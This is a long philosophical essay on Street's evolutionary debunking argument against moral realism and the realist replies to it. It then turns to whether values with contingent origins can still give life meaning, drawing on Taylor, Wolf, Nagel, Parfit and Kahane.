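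Finally, the adaptive link account explains more. On this account, people so often favour their own group over outsiders because members of their group were more likely to be relatives or to return favours. The tracking account can't explain this in its usual way, since few realists believe that outsiders matter less. It could treat the tendency as an exception, but it would then need a second explanation for a pattern that Street's account already explains very well. Her account also explains why people don't make certain judgments. For example, nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it, and her account explains this by the uselessness of such a habit, while the tracking account offers only the explanation that the judgment is false.

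### Artiga's crickets

Artiga defends the tracking account against all three objections, at least as an account of morality, though he doesn't claim to show that it is true.

Artiga thinks parsimony is irrelevant because the dilemma concerns what would follow if there were independent moral facts. Once we suppose that there are, we can't object to the tracking account for including them. If the objection is that such facts are unnecessary, it is an old objection to realism, and evolution adds nothing to it. He compares it to arguing first that we don't need angels to explain the world, and then, as if this were a new argument, that we don't need them to explain our beliefs about angels.

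He is right that Street can't use parsimony here to show that there are no moral facts. But on the tracking account, these facts helped to cause our beliefs, and even someone who accepts that the facts exist can ask whether our beliefs can be explained without them.

On clarity, Artiga replies that many realists think moral facts have effects. If an act's wrongness consists in natural facts about it, such as the suffering it causes, its wrongness can affect what happens. Street would have to refute every such view. This reply doesn't help realists like Enoch, who think moral facts cause nothing.

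Artiga's main argument is that the two explanations Street treats as rivals could both be true. Crickets have fine hairs near the end of the abdomen that respond to moving air. When the air moves as it does when a predator approaches, a nerve cell fires and the cricket jumps away. Crickets have this system partly because it makes them jump, and partly because the cell often fires when there really is a predator. An accurate signal that led to no response would be useless, and so would jumping at random moments. Artiga suggests that moral beliefs may likewise have helped our ancestors both because they were true and because they led to useful behaviour.

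So Street can't reject tracking just because the adaptive link account is correct. Artiga adds that it's unfair to complain that truth alone doesn't explain why moral beliefs were useful, since truth alone doesn't explain why a cricket's detections or anyone's visual perceptions are useful either. He could also use Street's explanation of why people don't scream at purple things.

But the cricket's jump is useful *because* there is a predator. Without predators, jumping would only waste energy. The case of feeding one's children would be parallel only if the duty to feed them had itself contributed to our ancestors' success. A mother did need to track some facts, such as which children were hers and whether they were hungry. Given those facts, feeding them helped spread her genes whether or not she had a duty to do it.

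A naturalist might answer that the duty consists in facts like these. Moral facts would then have been part of our ancestors' surroundings, and our ancestors could have tracked them as the crickets tracked predators. But the facts that made a belief useful aren't always facts a realist would want to call moral. Distrust of outsiders, for example, may have been useful because outsiders seldom returned favours. By the naturalist's reasoning, a duty to treat outsiders worse might consist in that fact.

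## Whether knowledge of objective values could be more than luck

Non-naturalists like Enoch think value facts cause nothing, so they can't say that our ancestors tracked moral facts the way crickets track predators. They accept that value truths played no part in natural selection, but they deny it follows that our value beliefs could match those truths only by luck.

Two things can match even though neither causes the other. *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* (Berker, 2014) gives the example of a friend who tells you that he will stay home sick tomorrow. You believe him, and the next day he does. Your belief didn't keep him at home, and his staying home didn't cause the belief you formed the day before, but his intention explains both.

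A *third-factor explanation* connects value beliefs with value truths through an ordinary fact that both helped to cause the belief and makes it true. Robert Nozick suggested such an explanation in 1981. He thought that the features that make it right to help one's children are the same features that make helping them spread one's genes.

### Survival, pleasure, rights and social needs

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, argues that realists face their hardest task in explaining why our normative beliefs correlate with independent normative truths. His own explanation runs roughly like this:

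1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection favoured creatures who valued things that helped them survive.
3. Things that help creatures survive tend to be good, because survival is good.
4. So selection pushed creatures towards value beliefs that tend to be true.

Suppose a woman thinks it good to share food with her family, partly because this habit kept her ancestors alive. If staying alive is good, then sharing food is good in at least one way, so she is right even though the goodness of survival didn't cause her belief. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony, after Leibniz's idea that God made mind and body match, though Enoch's version needs no God. He accepts that it may still be slightly lucky that selection favoured something good, but one small stroke of luck is easier to believe in than thousands of separate coincidences.

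However, selection favours whatever spreads genes, which isn't always survival. A male lion can spread his genes by killing another male's cubs. Enoch claims only that our beliefs tend to be true, so he can treat such cases as exceptions, but he then needs further value judgments to pick them out.

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune starts from pleasure and pain instead. Enjoying nourishing food, sex and their children's welfare helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, because it made them pursue these things harder. People also tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then selection has led us to value things that are usually good for us. On this account, selection made certain things pleasant, and therefore good, and also made people value them, so our ancestors didn't discover values that already existed.

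Skarsaune argues that evolution poses no new problem for realists, whether or not pleasure is good and pain is bad. If pleasure is good and pain is bad, selection has mostly pushed us towards the truth. If not, we are wrong to think root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic, and wrong about a huge number of similar things, so our value judgements would be hopelessly unreliable whatever the truth about evolution.

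The argument shows that realists needn't accept that most of our value beliefs are probably false, but it doesn't show how they know which of the two cases we are in. It also doesn't cover all of our value beliefs. Skarsaune accepts that selection may have misled us in other ways, for instance by making us favour our own group, but he thinks people can overcome these tendencies more easily than their aversion to a broken arm.

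Erik Wielenberg's version concerns moral rights. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, his third factor is a set of evolved cognitive faculties, such as reason, which selection favoured because they were useful. A creature needs these faculties to think "I have rights", and Wielenberg finds wide agreement that, if there are any rights, creatures with certain faculties have them. So if rights exist, a creature that believes it has some is correct. But this supports only the general belief that one has some rights. Darwin's bee-people could also reason, and they couldn't work out from that belief whether their brothers had a right to live.

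David Copp offers a naturalist variant, which Koon (2021) classes as a "thin" form of reductive naturalism. Copp thinks moral truths depend on which moral code would best enable a society to meet its needs, such as its need for peaceful cooperation. People who accepted roughly such a code cooperated better and had more descendants, so selection pushed moral beliefs towards the truth. If Copp is right about what moral truth is, the match between it and our beliefs isn't surprising. But a society can also meet some of its needs by robbing its neighbours, and people who think such robbery is wrong will doubt that he has described morality correctly.

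### The normative lottery

Each explanation begins with a claim about value, and Street asks how realists know this claim is true. Selection would have led us to think survival good and pain bad even if, independently of us, they weren't. She complains that Copp's account "merely trivially reasserts the coincidence" it was supposed to explain. She also thinks the original dilemma applies again to the claims realists use to answer it. If realists say that pleasure makes things good, they rely on a judgment that selection has influenced as much as any other.

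In *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It* (2016), Street compares realists to people who insist they have won the New York Lottery. Each coherent set of values is a ticket. Caligula holds one, the man who counts blades of grass holds another, and we hold a third. If exactly one ticket matches the independent truth, we need some reason to think it is ours. Someone who has seen her numbers in the newspaper can believe she has won, however unlikely it was. Realists have no comparable evidence for their values, so Street concludes that they have probably lost.

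*Moral Lottery* (2011) objects that Street assigns the wrong probabilities. We give every lottery ticket the same chance of winning because we know how the draw works. The truth about value wasn't settled by a random draw, so we have no similar reason to think "agony is good" is as likely to be true as "agony is bad".

That seems correct, and it weakens the argument from sheer numbers. But the process that gave us our values also gave us our sense of which values are likely to be true. A bee-person would find it obvious that the good of the hive matters more than a brother's life. She could offer her own third-factor explanation, on which selection favoured whatever helped the hive, and whatever helps the hive is good. If we reject her explanation and accept Enoch's, we must already trust our values more than hers.

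Realists answer, much as Blackburn did, that nobody can defend any basic way of forming beliefs from neutral ground, since we used our eyes even to learn about evolution. Street agrees, but thinks some circular explanations are still worth having. She contrasts two ways of defending our judgments about the objects around us:

- I judge that there are six chairs and a table here, and there are. My evolved capacity produced this judgment, so it must be reliable.
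- Creatures can bump into objects, eat them and be eaten by them. Those who detected objects accurately therefore tended to have more descendants, and I am descended from them.

The first defence is worthless. The second also relies on perception, but it explains why accuracy was useful. Street thinks third-factor explanations resemble the first.

A person who assumes only that pain and early death are bad can use that assumption to check which of her other beliefs about value natural selection is likely to have made accurate, and she may find that her distrust of outsiders is unlikely to be one of them. But this test is easier to pass than the equivalent test for perception. Selection tends to make any species approve of whatever helped it to spread, so most species that started from their own basic values would conclude that selection had been a good guide. Our eyesight could have failed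 its test more easily, because science might have shown that seeing things inaccurately was just as useful.

### Vavova's dilemma

Katia Vavova argues that Street can't bar realists from using their value beliefs and then conclude that they are mistaken. In *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, Katzke sets out the dilemma Vavova developed in papers from 2014 and 2021. Either we may rely on some value beliefs when we assess evolution's influence, or we may rely on none.

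If we may rely on some of our value judgments, we can use the obvious ones to check the rest. Someone who is sure that needless suffering is bad can see that natural selection gave her a correct value when it made her care for her children and a mistaken one when it made her indifferent to strangers.

If we may not rely on any of our beliefs about value, we have no reason to think that natural selection misled us. To think so, we would have to believe that what is good differs from what spreads our genes. Nearly everyone believes this, but it is itself a belief about value. Without any view about what is good, we couldn't tell whether selection had pushed us towards it or away from it.

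Street might answer that in this situation we would have no reason to think our beliefs true either, and that this is bad enough. Vavova replies that if we had to give up every belief we have no independent grounds for thinking true, we would have to give up our perceptual beliefs too. She prefers the principle that we should give up a belief when we have good reason to think it *mistaken*. Parfit makes a similar point with the example of a whimsical despot who demands proof that a clock is right but allows no assumptions about the time. Nobody could meet this demand, yet the clock might be accurate.

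Katzke thinks Street can escape this problem because she doesn't have to assert that the good and the adaptive differ. Realists already believe that they differ, so she can argue that realists' own beliefs, taken together, undermine realism. Her argument would then fail only against a realist like Katzke's imaginary Gabe, who thinks that whatever spreads our genes is right.

This preserves the premise, but it also lets realists reply from their own beliefs, including the belief that agony is bad. If Street uses their belief that morality and fitness differ, she can't refuse to let them use their beliefs about *where* the two differ. So Vavova's dilemma does block the move from evolution to complete scepticism. It helps less against the lottery, since the bee-people could use it just as well to defend their values against a bee philosopher.

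Whether this matters depends partly on how reasons for doubt work. In *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, Klenk (2017) argues that Andrew Moon's version of the third-factor reply works only on an externalist account of *defeaters*, the considerations that remove a person's justification for a belief. On such an account, whether a belief is defeated can depend on facts outside the believer's perspective, such as whether her source is reliable. We could then be justified and the bee-people not, although both groups had reasoned equally well and neither could tell from its own perspective which was justified.

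### Sensitivity and safety

Street says that our values could be right only by luck, and philosophers have two standard ways of making "luck" more precise:

- A belief is *sensitive* if the person wouldn't have held it had it been false.
- A belief is *safe* if the person couldn't easily have been wrong about it, or about closely similar matters, while forming beliefs in the same way.

Suppose a stopped clock shows ten past four, and a man happens to look at it at ten past four. His belief about the time is true but not sensitive, since he would have believed the same thing at five o'clock. It isn't safe either, because he could easily have looked a few minutes later and been wrong.

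In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) and earlier papers, Clarke-Doane argues that if realism is true, evolution gives us no reason to think our basic value beliefs fail either test. Most realists think the basic truths about value couldn't have been different. Whether a particular injection is wrong depends on what is in the syringe, but if it's wrong to cause agony for no reason, it's wrong in every possible world.

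Sensitivity then comes almost free. We would have to ask what we would have believed if gratuitous torture had been fine, and on this view there is no such possibility to consider. (On the usual theory of such conditionals, anything we say about an impossible situation is trivially true.)

It is harder to show that our value beliefs are safe, meaning that they couldn't easily have been false. A true belief can fail to be safe because the facts could easily have been different or because we could easily have believed something else. Basic value truths couldn't have been different, so our value beliefs are safe if they are true and we couldn't easily have had others. If selection made it nearly inevitable that we would think pain is bad, then the evolutionary explanation of that belief supports its safety.

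How easily we could have had different values depends on which alternative histories we consider. Our ancestors parted from those of bees more than 500 million years ago, so a history in which we evolved like bees and feel bound to kill our brothers is remote. We would hardly call a careful driver lucky to be alive because she might have been born an insect. A history in which we evolved to live more like bonobos is much closer. Many human societies have also tolerated slavery or left unwanted babies to die, so a modern reader's views on those subjects could have differed without any change in biology. By this test, the belief that one's own pain is bad is very safe if true, meaning that we could not easily have got it wrong. Many of our more admirable beliefs look less safe.

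The bee-people would meet the second condition too. Their values fit their way of life so well that they couldn't easily have had others. If they think that basic value truths are necessary, they can make Clarke-Doane's argument. But if we disagree with them about those truths, at least one side must be wrong, and its false beliefs will be just as stable as true ones. So a belief's stability rules out luck only if the belief is true. Street can grant that value truths are necessary and still ask why we should think we have found them.

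It's also doubtful that safety and sensitivity cover everything that could undermine a belief. Imagine an ancient sect whose members believe that 7,919 is prime because it is their sacred number, and they think nothing can divide what is sacred. The number is necessarily prime. Suppose the tradition is so old and rigid that nobody in the sect could easily have believed otherwise. Their belief then seems both sensitive and safe. But a member who learned why her people believed it should surely lose her confidence until she had checked the number by division. She would worry that the sect's reason for the belief has nothing to do with what makes it true. Third-factor explanations try to remove this worry, so realists may still need one even if Clarke-Doane is right about safety.

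Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) suggests a different way to remove the luck. If properties are so plentiful that the bee-people's word "good" picks out one of its own, they could be right about their property while we are right about ours. Neither group would then need luck to be right. In his 2026 comments on that book, Clarke-Doane adds that inquirers want to speak truly in a very natural language, whose terms match real divisions in the world, and not just in any language. If realists say that our concept of goodness is more natural than the bee-people's, they have to explain how evolution gave us the better concept, and the problem of luck returns. If they don't say this, they avoid the problem but can't say that the bee-people are missing anything, and people still have to decide which of the two properties to live by.

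### Whether mathematics is in the same position

Numbers don't cause anything either, but hardly anyone thinks arithmetic is guesswork. If realists about mathematics don't need a causal explanation of their knowledge, perhaps realists about value don't need one either.

Joyce tried to separate the two cases. He thought it hard to see how believing that one and one make two could have helped our ancestors unless it was true. If a man saw one lion go behind a bush and then another, and believed that one and one make zero, he would wrongly conclude that it was safe to go there.

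Clarke-Doane replied in 2012 that the man needs a truth about lions, not about numbers. If there is one lion behind the bush, and another lion there that isn't the first, then there are at least two lions behind the bush. A logician can state this without mentioning numbers, and the man would be in just as much danger if numbers didn't exist. So the realist's mathematical truths seem as unnecessary to this explanation as duties are to explaining why parents feed their children. An argument that refutes realism about value on these grounds also threatens realism about mathematics.

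The comparison with mathematics shows that values' lack of causal power doesn't by itself rule out knowledge of them, but the two cases differ. Elementary arithmetic corresponds closely to facts about lions and other objects, which our ancestors had to get right. A duty to feed one's children corresponds to facts about hunger and kinship, but people who agree about all those facts can still disagree about the duty. Nearly every theory in physics also relies on mathematics, whereas no science needs the premise that cruelty is wrong. Finally, mathematicians can accept several geometries at once, but the woman deciding whether to leave her job to look after her father can't settle her question by adopting two systems of ethics.

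### Whether pain is bad whatever we think of it

The badness of pain is the realist's best case. Nearly everyone is sure of it, almost any creature that feels pain will avoid it, and we know what pain is like from feeling it. In her 2006 paper, Street considers only the claim that a person's pain gives *that person* a reason to stop it. She asks realists whether a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it unreflectively takes it as something to be stopped.

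If they say no, they must hold that the patient whom Street's imaginary drug causes to enjoy the sensation in his broken leg still has a reason to end it. They also face the Darwinian dilemma again, since selection explains why most of us dislike such sensations.

If realists say yes, a sensation is pain partly because of the sufferer's attitude. Street concludes that the pain's badness depends on that attitude, so it isn't the independent kind of badness that realists want.

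Skarsaune objects that Street's phrase covers four different states: disliking a sensation, feeling pushed to get away from it, believing that one has a reason to get away from it, and believing that it is bad. A dog can feel pain without having any concept of a reason, so the last two states can't be part of what pain is. But realists never denied that the badness of pain depends on the first two. Parfit thought that disliking a sensation is part of what makes it painful, and Nagel thought that physical pain involves an involuntary aversion. They claim that pain is bad whatever anyone *judges* about it, and that a man in agony who judges that his agony isn't bad for him is mistaken.

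This reply seems right about what realists have said, and it narrows the dispute. Both sides can agree that nothing hurts unless a creature minds it. They still disagree about a hypothetical penitent who hates the whip as much as anyone but thinks, after reflecting on everything he values, that hating it gives him no reason to stop whipping himself. For Street, whether the penitent is right depends on the rest of his attitudes, and if his judgment really survives that scrutiny, he has made no mistake. A realist thinks he has a reason to stop, even if another reason outweighs it. Actual ascetics don't provide a test because, as Skarsaune notes, they usually value pain for its effect on the soul and don't deny that it is bad in itself.

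Most people will agree with the realist about this penitent, and their belief would be unusually safe if true. But the lottery argument still applies to that belief. We are directly aware of how the whip feels and of wanting the whipping to stop. It's less clear that we are directly aware of a *reason* to stop it that would remain if none of our values supported stopping it.

Skarsaune's argument also does little to show that anyone other than the sufferer has a reason to prevent the pain. Its premise is that pain is bad for the person who suffers it. Caligula agrees that his victims' pain is bad for them, and he inflicts it for that reason. To show that he has a reason to stop, a realist must also claim that one person's pain gives everyone a reason to prevent it. That claim is much less secure, since natural selection had no obvious tendency to make people believe it about strangers' pain.

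### Whether constructivists escape

Street thinks her own view needs no luck, because on that view our values determine what is true about our reasons. Berker argues that she is in much the same position as the realists.

Street's explanation works best for people's judgments about their own reasons. If Ruth judges that she has reason to spare lobsters, and the judgment fits everything else she values, it is true. But people also judge what others have reason to do, as Street does when she says that Caligula has reason to torture people. On her view, the truth of that judgment depends on Caligula's values, not hers. Selection influenced judgments about other people's reasons too, and making such a judgment doesn't make it true.

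Street could say that we infer other people's reasons. We find out what Ann values, apply the constructivist theory, and conclude that she ought to buy a calculator. But Berker points out that a realist who thinks pain is bad can do the same. He finds out what hurts Ann, applies his theory, and concludes that she has a reason to avoid it. Both need a principle for inferring facts about reasons from ordinary facts. If the realist begs the question by assuming his principle, then Street should count as doing so too, as Shafer-Landau also argued.

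She replies that her principle doesn't come from human values, and that an alien with completely different values could become a constructivist through the same arguments. Berker doubts this, because an alien whose most certain belief was that Caligula has no reason to torture would reject her theory.

He also thinks Street needs substantive judgments to fill in the details. In one of her examples, Beth believes she has conclusive reason both to eat a bowl of chilli and to live a long life. She doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she is deathly allergic. Street says the judgment that is more deeply Beth's should win, and that depth depends on how strongly Beth holds it and how central it is to her other values. But these two measures can conflict, and somebody has to decide how to combine them. Two philosophers who combined them differently would have a real disagreement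 about what people ought to do, and neither would simply be misusing a word.

A constructivist might say that her formula only describes what reasons are, so it isn't a value judgment that selection could have distorted. Berker answers that the problem arises anyway, because the formula, if true, states a fact that causes nothing, and Street's challenge was to explain how evolved creatures could know such facts. The constructivist has less to explain than a realist with a long list of independent values. But if she can defend her formula by careful reflection, it's hard to see why realists can't defend their principles in the same way.

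Selection presumably shaped our sense of what counts as evidence, so Street's argument seems to threaten realism about evidence as well as realism about value. She accepts this and argues for constructivism about both. She imagines someone who agrees that the Moon's lack of water makes intelligent life there less likely, but who counts only amusing considerations as reasons for belief. He announces that there is intelligent life on the Moon. Street thinks he doesn't really believe it, because believing something involves treating evidence about it as a reason. On her view, no believer could be badly wrong about whether evidence is a reason for belief, so we don't need luck to get this right.

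The course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) points out a gap in this argument. A man might believe the *philosophical* claim that evidence is never a reason for belief because an eminent philosopher told him so. He has treated her testimony as evidence, so he really does believe the claim, but it is false. If this is possible, people can be wrong about reasons for belief, and Street hasn't shown that these reasons depend on our attitudes. In an abstract for the *SU-UU Joint Seminar in Practical Philosophy*, Evers also argues that realists about reasons for belief can resist both sides of Street's dilemma.

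Street could reply that evidence is less vulnerable than value to her argument, because creatures who followed evidence often survived by learning the truth about predators and food. But this explains only why following evidence was useful. The explanation doesn't require the further claim that evidence is a *reason* to believe something, just as an explanation of parental care doesn't require that parents have a duty to provide it. If we can know that we ought to believe what the evidence supports even though that fact plays no part in explaining our belief, then the same feature of value facts can't by itself stop us from knowing that agony is bad.

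## Whether a contingent origin undermines meaning in life

Someone might leave the puzzle about moral knowledge to philosophers and still feel uneasy about the history of her own values. Natural selection, upbringing and chance gave her the things she lives for, and a different history would have given her others. She may wonder whether her life can really have any meaning. Her worry could rest on any of three claims, all of which people express by calling our values contingent:

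1. Our values have accidental causes.
2. If the causes had been different, we would have had different values.
3. Our values have a claim on us only because we hold them.

Suppose Nora has spent thirty years running a choir. She started singing because her parents happened to live next to a church with a good choirmaster. If they had lived next to a football pitch, she might have given those years to football. So the first two claims are true of her.

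The third claim doesn't follow from the first two. A surgeon who washes her hands before operating probably wouldn't have done so if she had trained in 1800, but clean hands prevent infections whatever she thinks. A realist can similarly say that singing was worth Nora's time all along, and that she was lucky to live near a choir. The luck may make us doubt whether she *knows* that singing is worthwhile, as Street's lottery argument suggests, but that is a separate problem. The third claim could also be true without the second. If Kantian constructivists are right, every agent is committed to some of the same values whatever their history, but those values bind agents only because of that commitment.

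The third claim is close to Humean constructivism, and it doesn't imply that nothing matters. Jokes are presumably funny only because somebody finds them funny, but nobody concludes from this that there are no funny jokes. To get from "singing matters only because people care about it" to "singing doesn't matter", we need the further premise that a thing matters only if it would matter even if nobody cared about it.

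### Sisyphus and the stone

In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, and each time it reaches the top it rolls back down. The American philosopher Richard Taylor used the story in *Good and Evil* (1970) as a picture of a meaningless life. He thought it was meaningless because the work achieves nothing, and that a lighter stone wouldn't help.

Taylor then gave two variations of the story. In one, the stones stay at the top and Sisyphus builds a beautiful temple from them, but once he finishes it he has nothing to do for eternity except look at it. In the other, the stone still rolls back, but the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put something in his veins that makes him want to roll stones, so he spends eternity doing what he most wants to do.

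This is a fair model of evolved desire if we replace the gods with natural selection. Taylor compared Sisyphus to the glow-worms in New Zealand's caves, which spend months luring insects, turn into short-lived winged adults, lay eggs and die, so that their young can do the same. He thought human lives followed much the same pattern, except that we are aware of it. Sisyphus's desire is also contingent, since the gods could have made him want to dig ditches instead.

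The model is misleading in two ways, though. Sisyphus has only one desire, so he has nothing to check it against, whereas Nora can ask whether the choir leaves her enough time for her children. The gods also changed the mind of a man who had hated the stone. Anyone who learned he had been drugged into loving his punishment would have a grievance, but Nora has no such grievance against her parents for choosing their flat. Some of our discomfort about Sisyphus may therefore come from the manipulation.

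Taylor concluded that this Sisyphus has a meaningful life. His labour is as pointless as ever when seen from outside, but Taylor thought that a life's meaning comes from within the person living it.

Susan Wolf disagrees in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010). She thinks a life gets meaning from loving things worth loving and engaging with them positively. A doctor who saves lives but is bored and alienated does not love the work. Someone who devotes herself to her goldfish, or to copying out *War and Peace* by hand, lacks a worthy object, and so does Sisyphus. Wolf argues that feeling fulfilled normally involves seeing what one does as good in some way, so a fulfilled Sisyphus would be under an illusion.

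Taylor might reply that the drug gives Sisyphus a desire without any opinion about stones. But then Sisyphus resembles Quinn's man who turns on radios, and it's doubtful that a bare urge could make a life meaningful. If Sisyphus does see something worthwhile in rolling stones, we can ask whether he is right.

Wolf requires that the worth of what a person loves be at least partly independent of that person, and she admits that she has no satisfactory theory of objective value. Much of what she wants doesn't need value realism. On Street's view, a man who copies out novels can be wrong to think this worthwhile, for example if he cares above all about being useful and nobody wants the copies. Shared activities also have standards that no single member made up, so a musician's note can be flat even if the musician likes it.

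A better test is a whole city of people who love rolling stones. They coach each other, argue about technique and write histories of the great ascents, so each of them meets a standard beyond herself. Wolf doubts that their agreement can make the activity worthwhile, because if one person's enthusiasm can't, it's unclear why ten thousand people's could. A realist can say that the whole city is wasting its time, and a Humean can too, but only from her own standpoint. It's hard to be confident that either should, since mountaineering and chess are fairly similar to rolling stones, and few people think that a life devoted to chess is meaningless. Wolf's condition seems to need a standard beyond the individual, but it's much less clear whether that standard must be independent of everyone's attitudes.

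### Stepping back

Thomas Nagel thought people usually give bad reasons for calling life absurd. In *The Absurd* (1971), he considers the complaint that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. He replies that if this is so, nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. He also rejects the complaint that life is short, because a life that is absurd for seventy years would be infinitely absurd if it went on for ever. A third complaint is that every justification leads to another and the chain never ends. Nagel answers that many chains end satisfactorily within a life, as when someone takes aspirin for a headache and needs no further purpose to justify it.

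Nagel's own explanation of absurdity is that we can't help taking our lives seriously, yet we can always step back and see everything we take seriously as arbitrary or open to doubt. A mouse can't step back in this way, so its life isn't absurd.

Learning about evolution is one vivid way to step back from our values, but Nagel's doubt doesn't depend on it. Creatures whose values were inevitable could still ask what justified those values as a whole. Street would object, as she did to Korsgaard, that someone who sets aside all her values at once has nothing left by which to judge them, so her failure to find a justification isn't evidence against them. Nagel partly anticipates this objection. He compares the sense of absurdity to scepticism about the senses, which we can't refute and which doesn't stop us from trusting our eyes.

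Nagel recommends meeting absurdity with irony, and he thinks Camus's proud defiance shows that Camus failed to see how unimportant the situation is. Kahane (2016), in *If Nothing Matters*, points out that Nagel's recommendation has the same fault, because if there is no reason to do anything, there is no reason to be ironic.

### Hare's guest and Parfit's life

Reading Camus also led Hare's Swiss guest to conclude that nothing mattered. Hare believed the young man had assumed that mattering was something things do, and had then failed to observe anything doing it. Hare explained that the word "matters" only expresses concern, which seems to have helped, because the guest ate a hearty breakfast the next morning. Hare thought that someone like the guest could say "Nothing matters" only as play-acting.

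Parfit thought Hare had missed the obvious reply to his guest, that some things, such as suffering, do matter. Hare couldn't offer this as a truth about suffering, because on his view nothing could be truly described as mattering. In *On What Matters*, Parfit went further, claiming that without irreducibly normative truths, nothing would matter and no way of living would be better or worse than another. He added that he, Sidgwick and the philosopher W. D. Ross would then have "wasted much of our lives".

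In *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, Schroeder tries to reassure Parfit that his life was worthwhile. He argues that Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* was one of the century's most important contributions to ethics, that progress in ethics is among the things that matter most, and that nobody who contributes so much to something so important has wasted his life. Error theorists about all value would have to reject part of this argument. But Schroeder thinks that facts about what matters reduce to other facts, and that any reduction that conflicted with these premises would be a bad one. If a reduction consistent with the premises succeeds, Parfit's life was worthwhile. Parfit would answer that no such reduction is possible, because progress in ethics wouldn't matter if mattering were reducible.

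Kahane sets out the reasoning behind the guest's despair as a short argument:

1. Nothing matters objectively.
2. For something to matter just is for it to matter objectively.
3. So nothing matters.

Parfit rejects the first premise and Hare rejects the second. But, as Mackie noticed, Parfit could be right about what people mean and Hare about what the world contains, in which case both premises would be true and the guest would be right.

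Street, like Hare, rejects the second premise. Her paper *Nothing "Really" Matters, but That's Not What Matters* (2017) appeared in *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a volume of essays on Parfit. According to McDonald's (2018) review of the volume, she argues that Parfit confuses whether there are normative reasons with whether there are reasons robustly independent of our attitudes. Parfit makes the same mistake with Williams, treating a denial of external reasons as a denial of all reasons. Everyone can understand the thought that a headache is a reason to take aspirin without having a theory of what makes it true. So Nora can sincerely say that singing matters, and need only give up the claim that it would matter whatever anyone valued.

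Kahane warns against arguing that, because some things obviously matter, the second premise must be false if the first is true. The second premise is about what our words and thoughts commit us to, and being certain that suffering matters doesn't settle that. Someone with the same certainty could equally well reject the first premise and become a realist. Street therefore needs independent evidence about how people use the idea of mattering. The PhilPapers survey provides a little, since a third of philosophers called the meaning of life subjective, apparently without thinking that they had denied that life has meaning.

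Larry Temkin, another contributor to the volume, thinks that Parfit's choice between robust values and nihilism leaves out many values of intermediate strength, including some that depend on minds or aren't universal. In his review of *Does Anything Really Matter?*, Sepielli suspects that "robust" here stands for whatever would keep the universe from looking cold and indifferent, rather than for any of the usual metaethical properties. If so, Street's distinction could be correct and Parfit could still feel that he had lost something.

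### If the guest was right

Kahane asks what would follow if nothing were worth doing or caring about, however much people cared. He calls this view *nihilism* and thinks that, if it were true, nobody would have grounds for despair. Despair is a response to something bad, and if nothing is bad, then the absence of value isn't bad either. Someone who took nihilism as a reason for suicide would be making a mistake, because if nihilism is true, there is no reason to do anything.

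In *No Point of View Except Ours?*, Elson finds the despair easier to understand. Many people hope for guidance that doesn't depend on luck and importance that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. They lose that hope if there is no objective point of view. Kahane can answer that on the nihilist's own view this loss isn't bad, but people can be disappointed without first concluding that they have a reason to be. Elson's point also applies to Street's view, which can't guarantee that guidance is free of luck. He even argues that thinking our reasons depend on our motivations is in one way more depressing than thinking we have no reasons at all.

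*Believing* nihilism is another matter, according to Kahane. Mackie and others expected people to go on much as before. Kahane argues that they wouldn't:

1. Someone who comes to believe that nothing matters will stop believing that particular things matter, just as someone who decides there are no witches stops believing that his neighbour is one.
2. What people care about usually follows what they think valuable. A bird-watcher who comes to find the hobby completely worthless will normally stop caring about it.
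3. So someone who really believed in nihilism would probably stop caring about most, or at least many, of the things she now thinks valuable.

Kahane expects aversion to pain, hunger and cold to survive, but not moral ideals, long-term plans or personal projects. To show that people can stop caring without being sad, he describes patients with brain damage who sit motionless for long periods unless someone speaks to them. One said after recovering that nothing had mattered. Kahane doesn't claim that a philosophical argument would have this effect.

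The second step is less secure than it looks. A person who decides that bird-watching is worthless usually gives it up partly because she has something better to do. If everything is equally worthless, she has no better alternative. Love for one's children may also be closer to the aversion to cold than to a conclusion about value, in which case it could survive too. But Kahane is probably right about projects that people keep up mainly because they think them important, such as a long campaign for a law that will never benefit them.

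He then offers a practical argument, modelled on Pascal's wager about God:

| | If nothing matters | If some things matter |
|---|---|---|
| We believe some things matter | Neither good nor bad | We can respond to what matters |
| We believe nothing matters | Neither good nor bad | We stop responding to much of what matters |

Believing in nihilism can therefore do harm and can never do any good, so Kahane thinks we have reason to avoid believing or even investigating it. His argument is no evidence that nihilism is false. It also assumes that our values are more likely to be roughly right than hopelessly wrong, since otherwise acting on them might be worse than doing nothing. Street uses her lottery argument to deny that realists are entitled to this assumption. Kahane replies that if all our value beliefs were mistaken, the most likely explanation would be that there was nothing for them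 to be right about, which is nihilism.

None of this gives Nora a reason to avoid Humean constructivism, on which she can go on believing that singing matters.

### What a commitment should depend on

In *Immoral realism*, Hayward (2019) thinks Parfit's claim is morally objectionable. We judge people partly by what would make them abandon their commitments. Most of us would understand if a man felt he owed his partner less after discovering that she had deceived him for five years. But a man who would feel he owed her less if she put on weight is a brute, even if she never puts on any.

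Parfit's claim makes all our commitments depend on whether there are non-natural truths. Since such truths cause nothing, a woman's pain, her feelings and her history with her partner would be the same with or without them. Hayward thinks that if her partner decided she didn't matter because there were no such truths, he would be betraying her, much as he would be if he decided it because his baseball team had lost.

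A realist can answer that "I ought to comfort her" *is* a non-natural truth, so it doesn't depend on a separate one. Hayward, following Shamik Dasgupta, replies that realists shouldn't call a non-natural feature "goodness" until they have shown that we ought to care about it. Realists also say that the basic truths about value are necessary, so the worrying condition could never arise. But people change their minds about metaphysics, and a realist can reasonably ask what she should do if she changes hers. David Lewis suggested that she might then adopt some other theory as second best. But if that theory can support her commitments, it's no longer obvious why she needed the first.

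Hayward's argument makes it plausible that most people's devotion to each other never rested on non-natural truths. He accepts that it doesn't rule out such truths. It also doesn't show that Parfit misunderstood the word "matters", since a correct theory could have implications we would be ashamed to act on.

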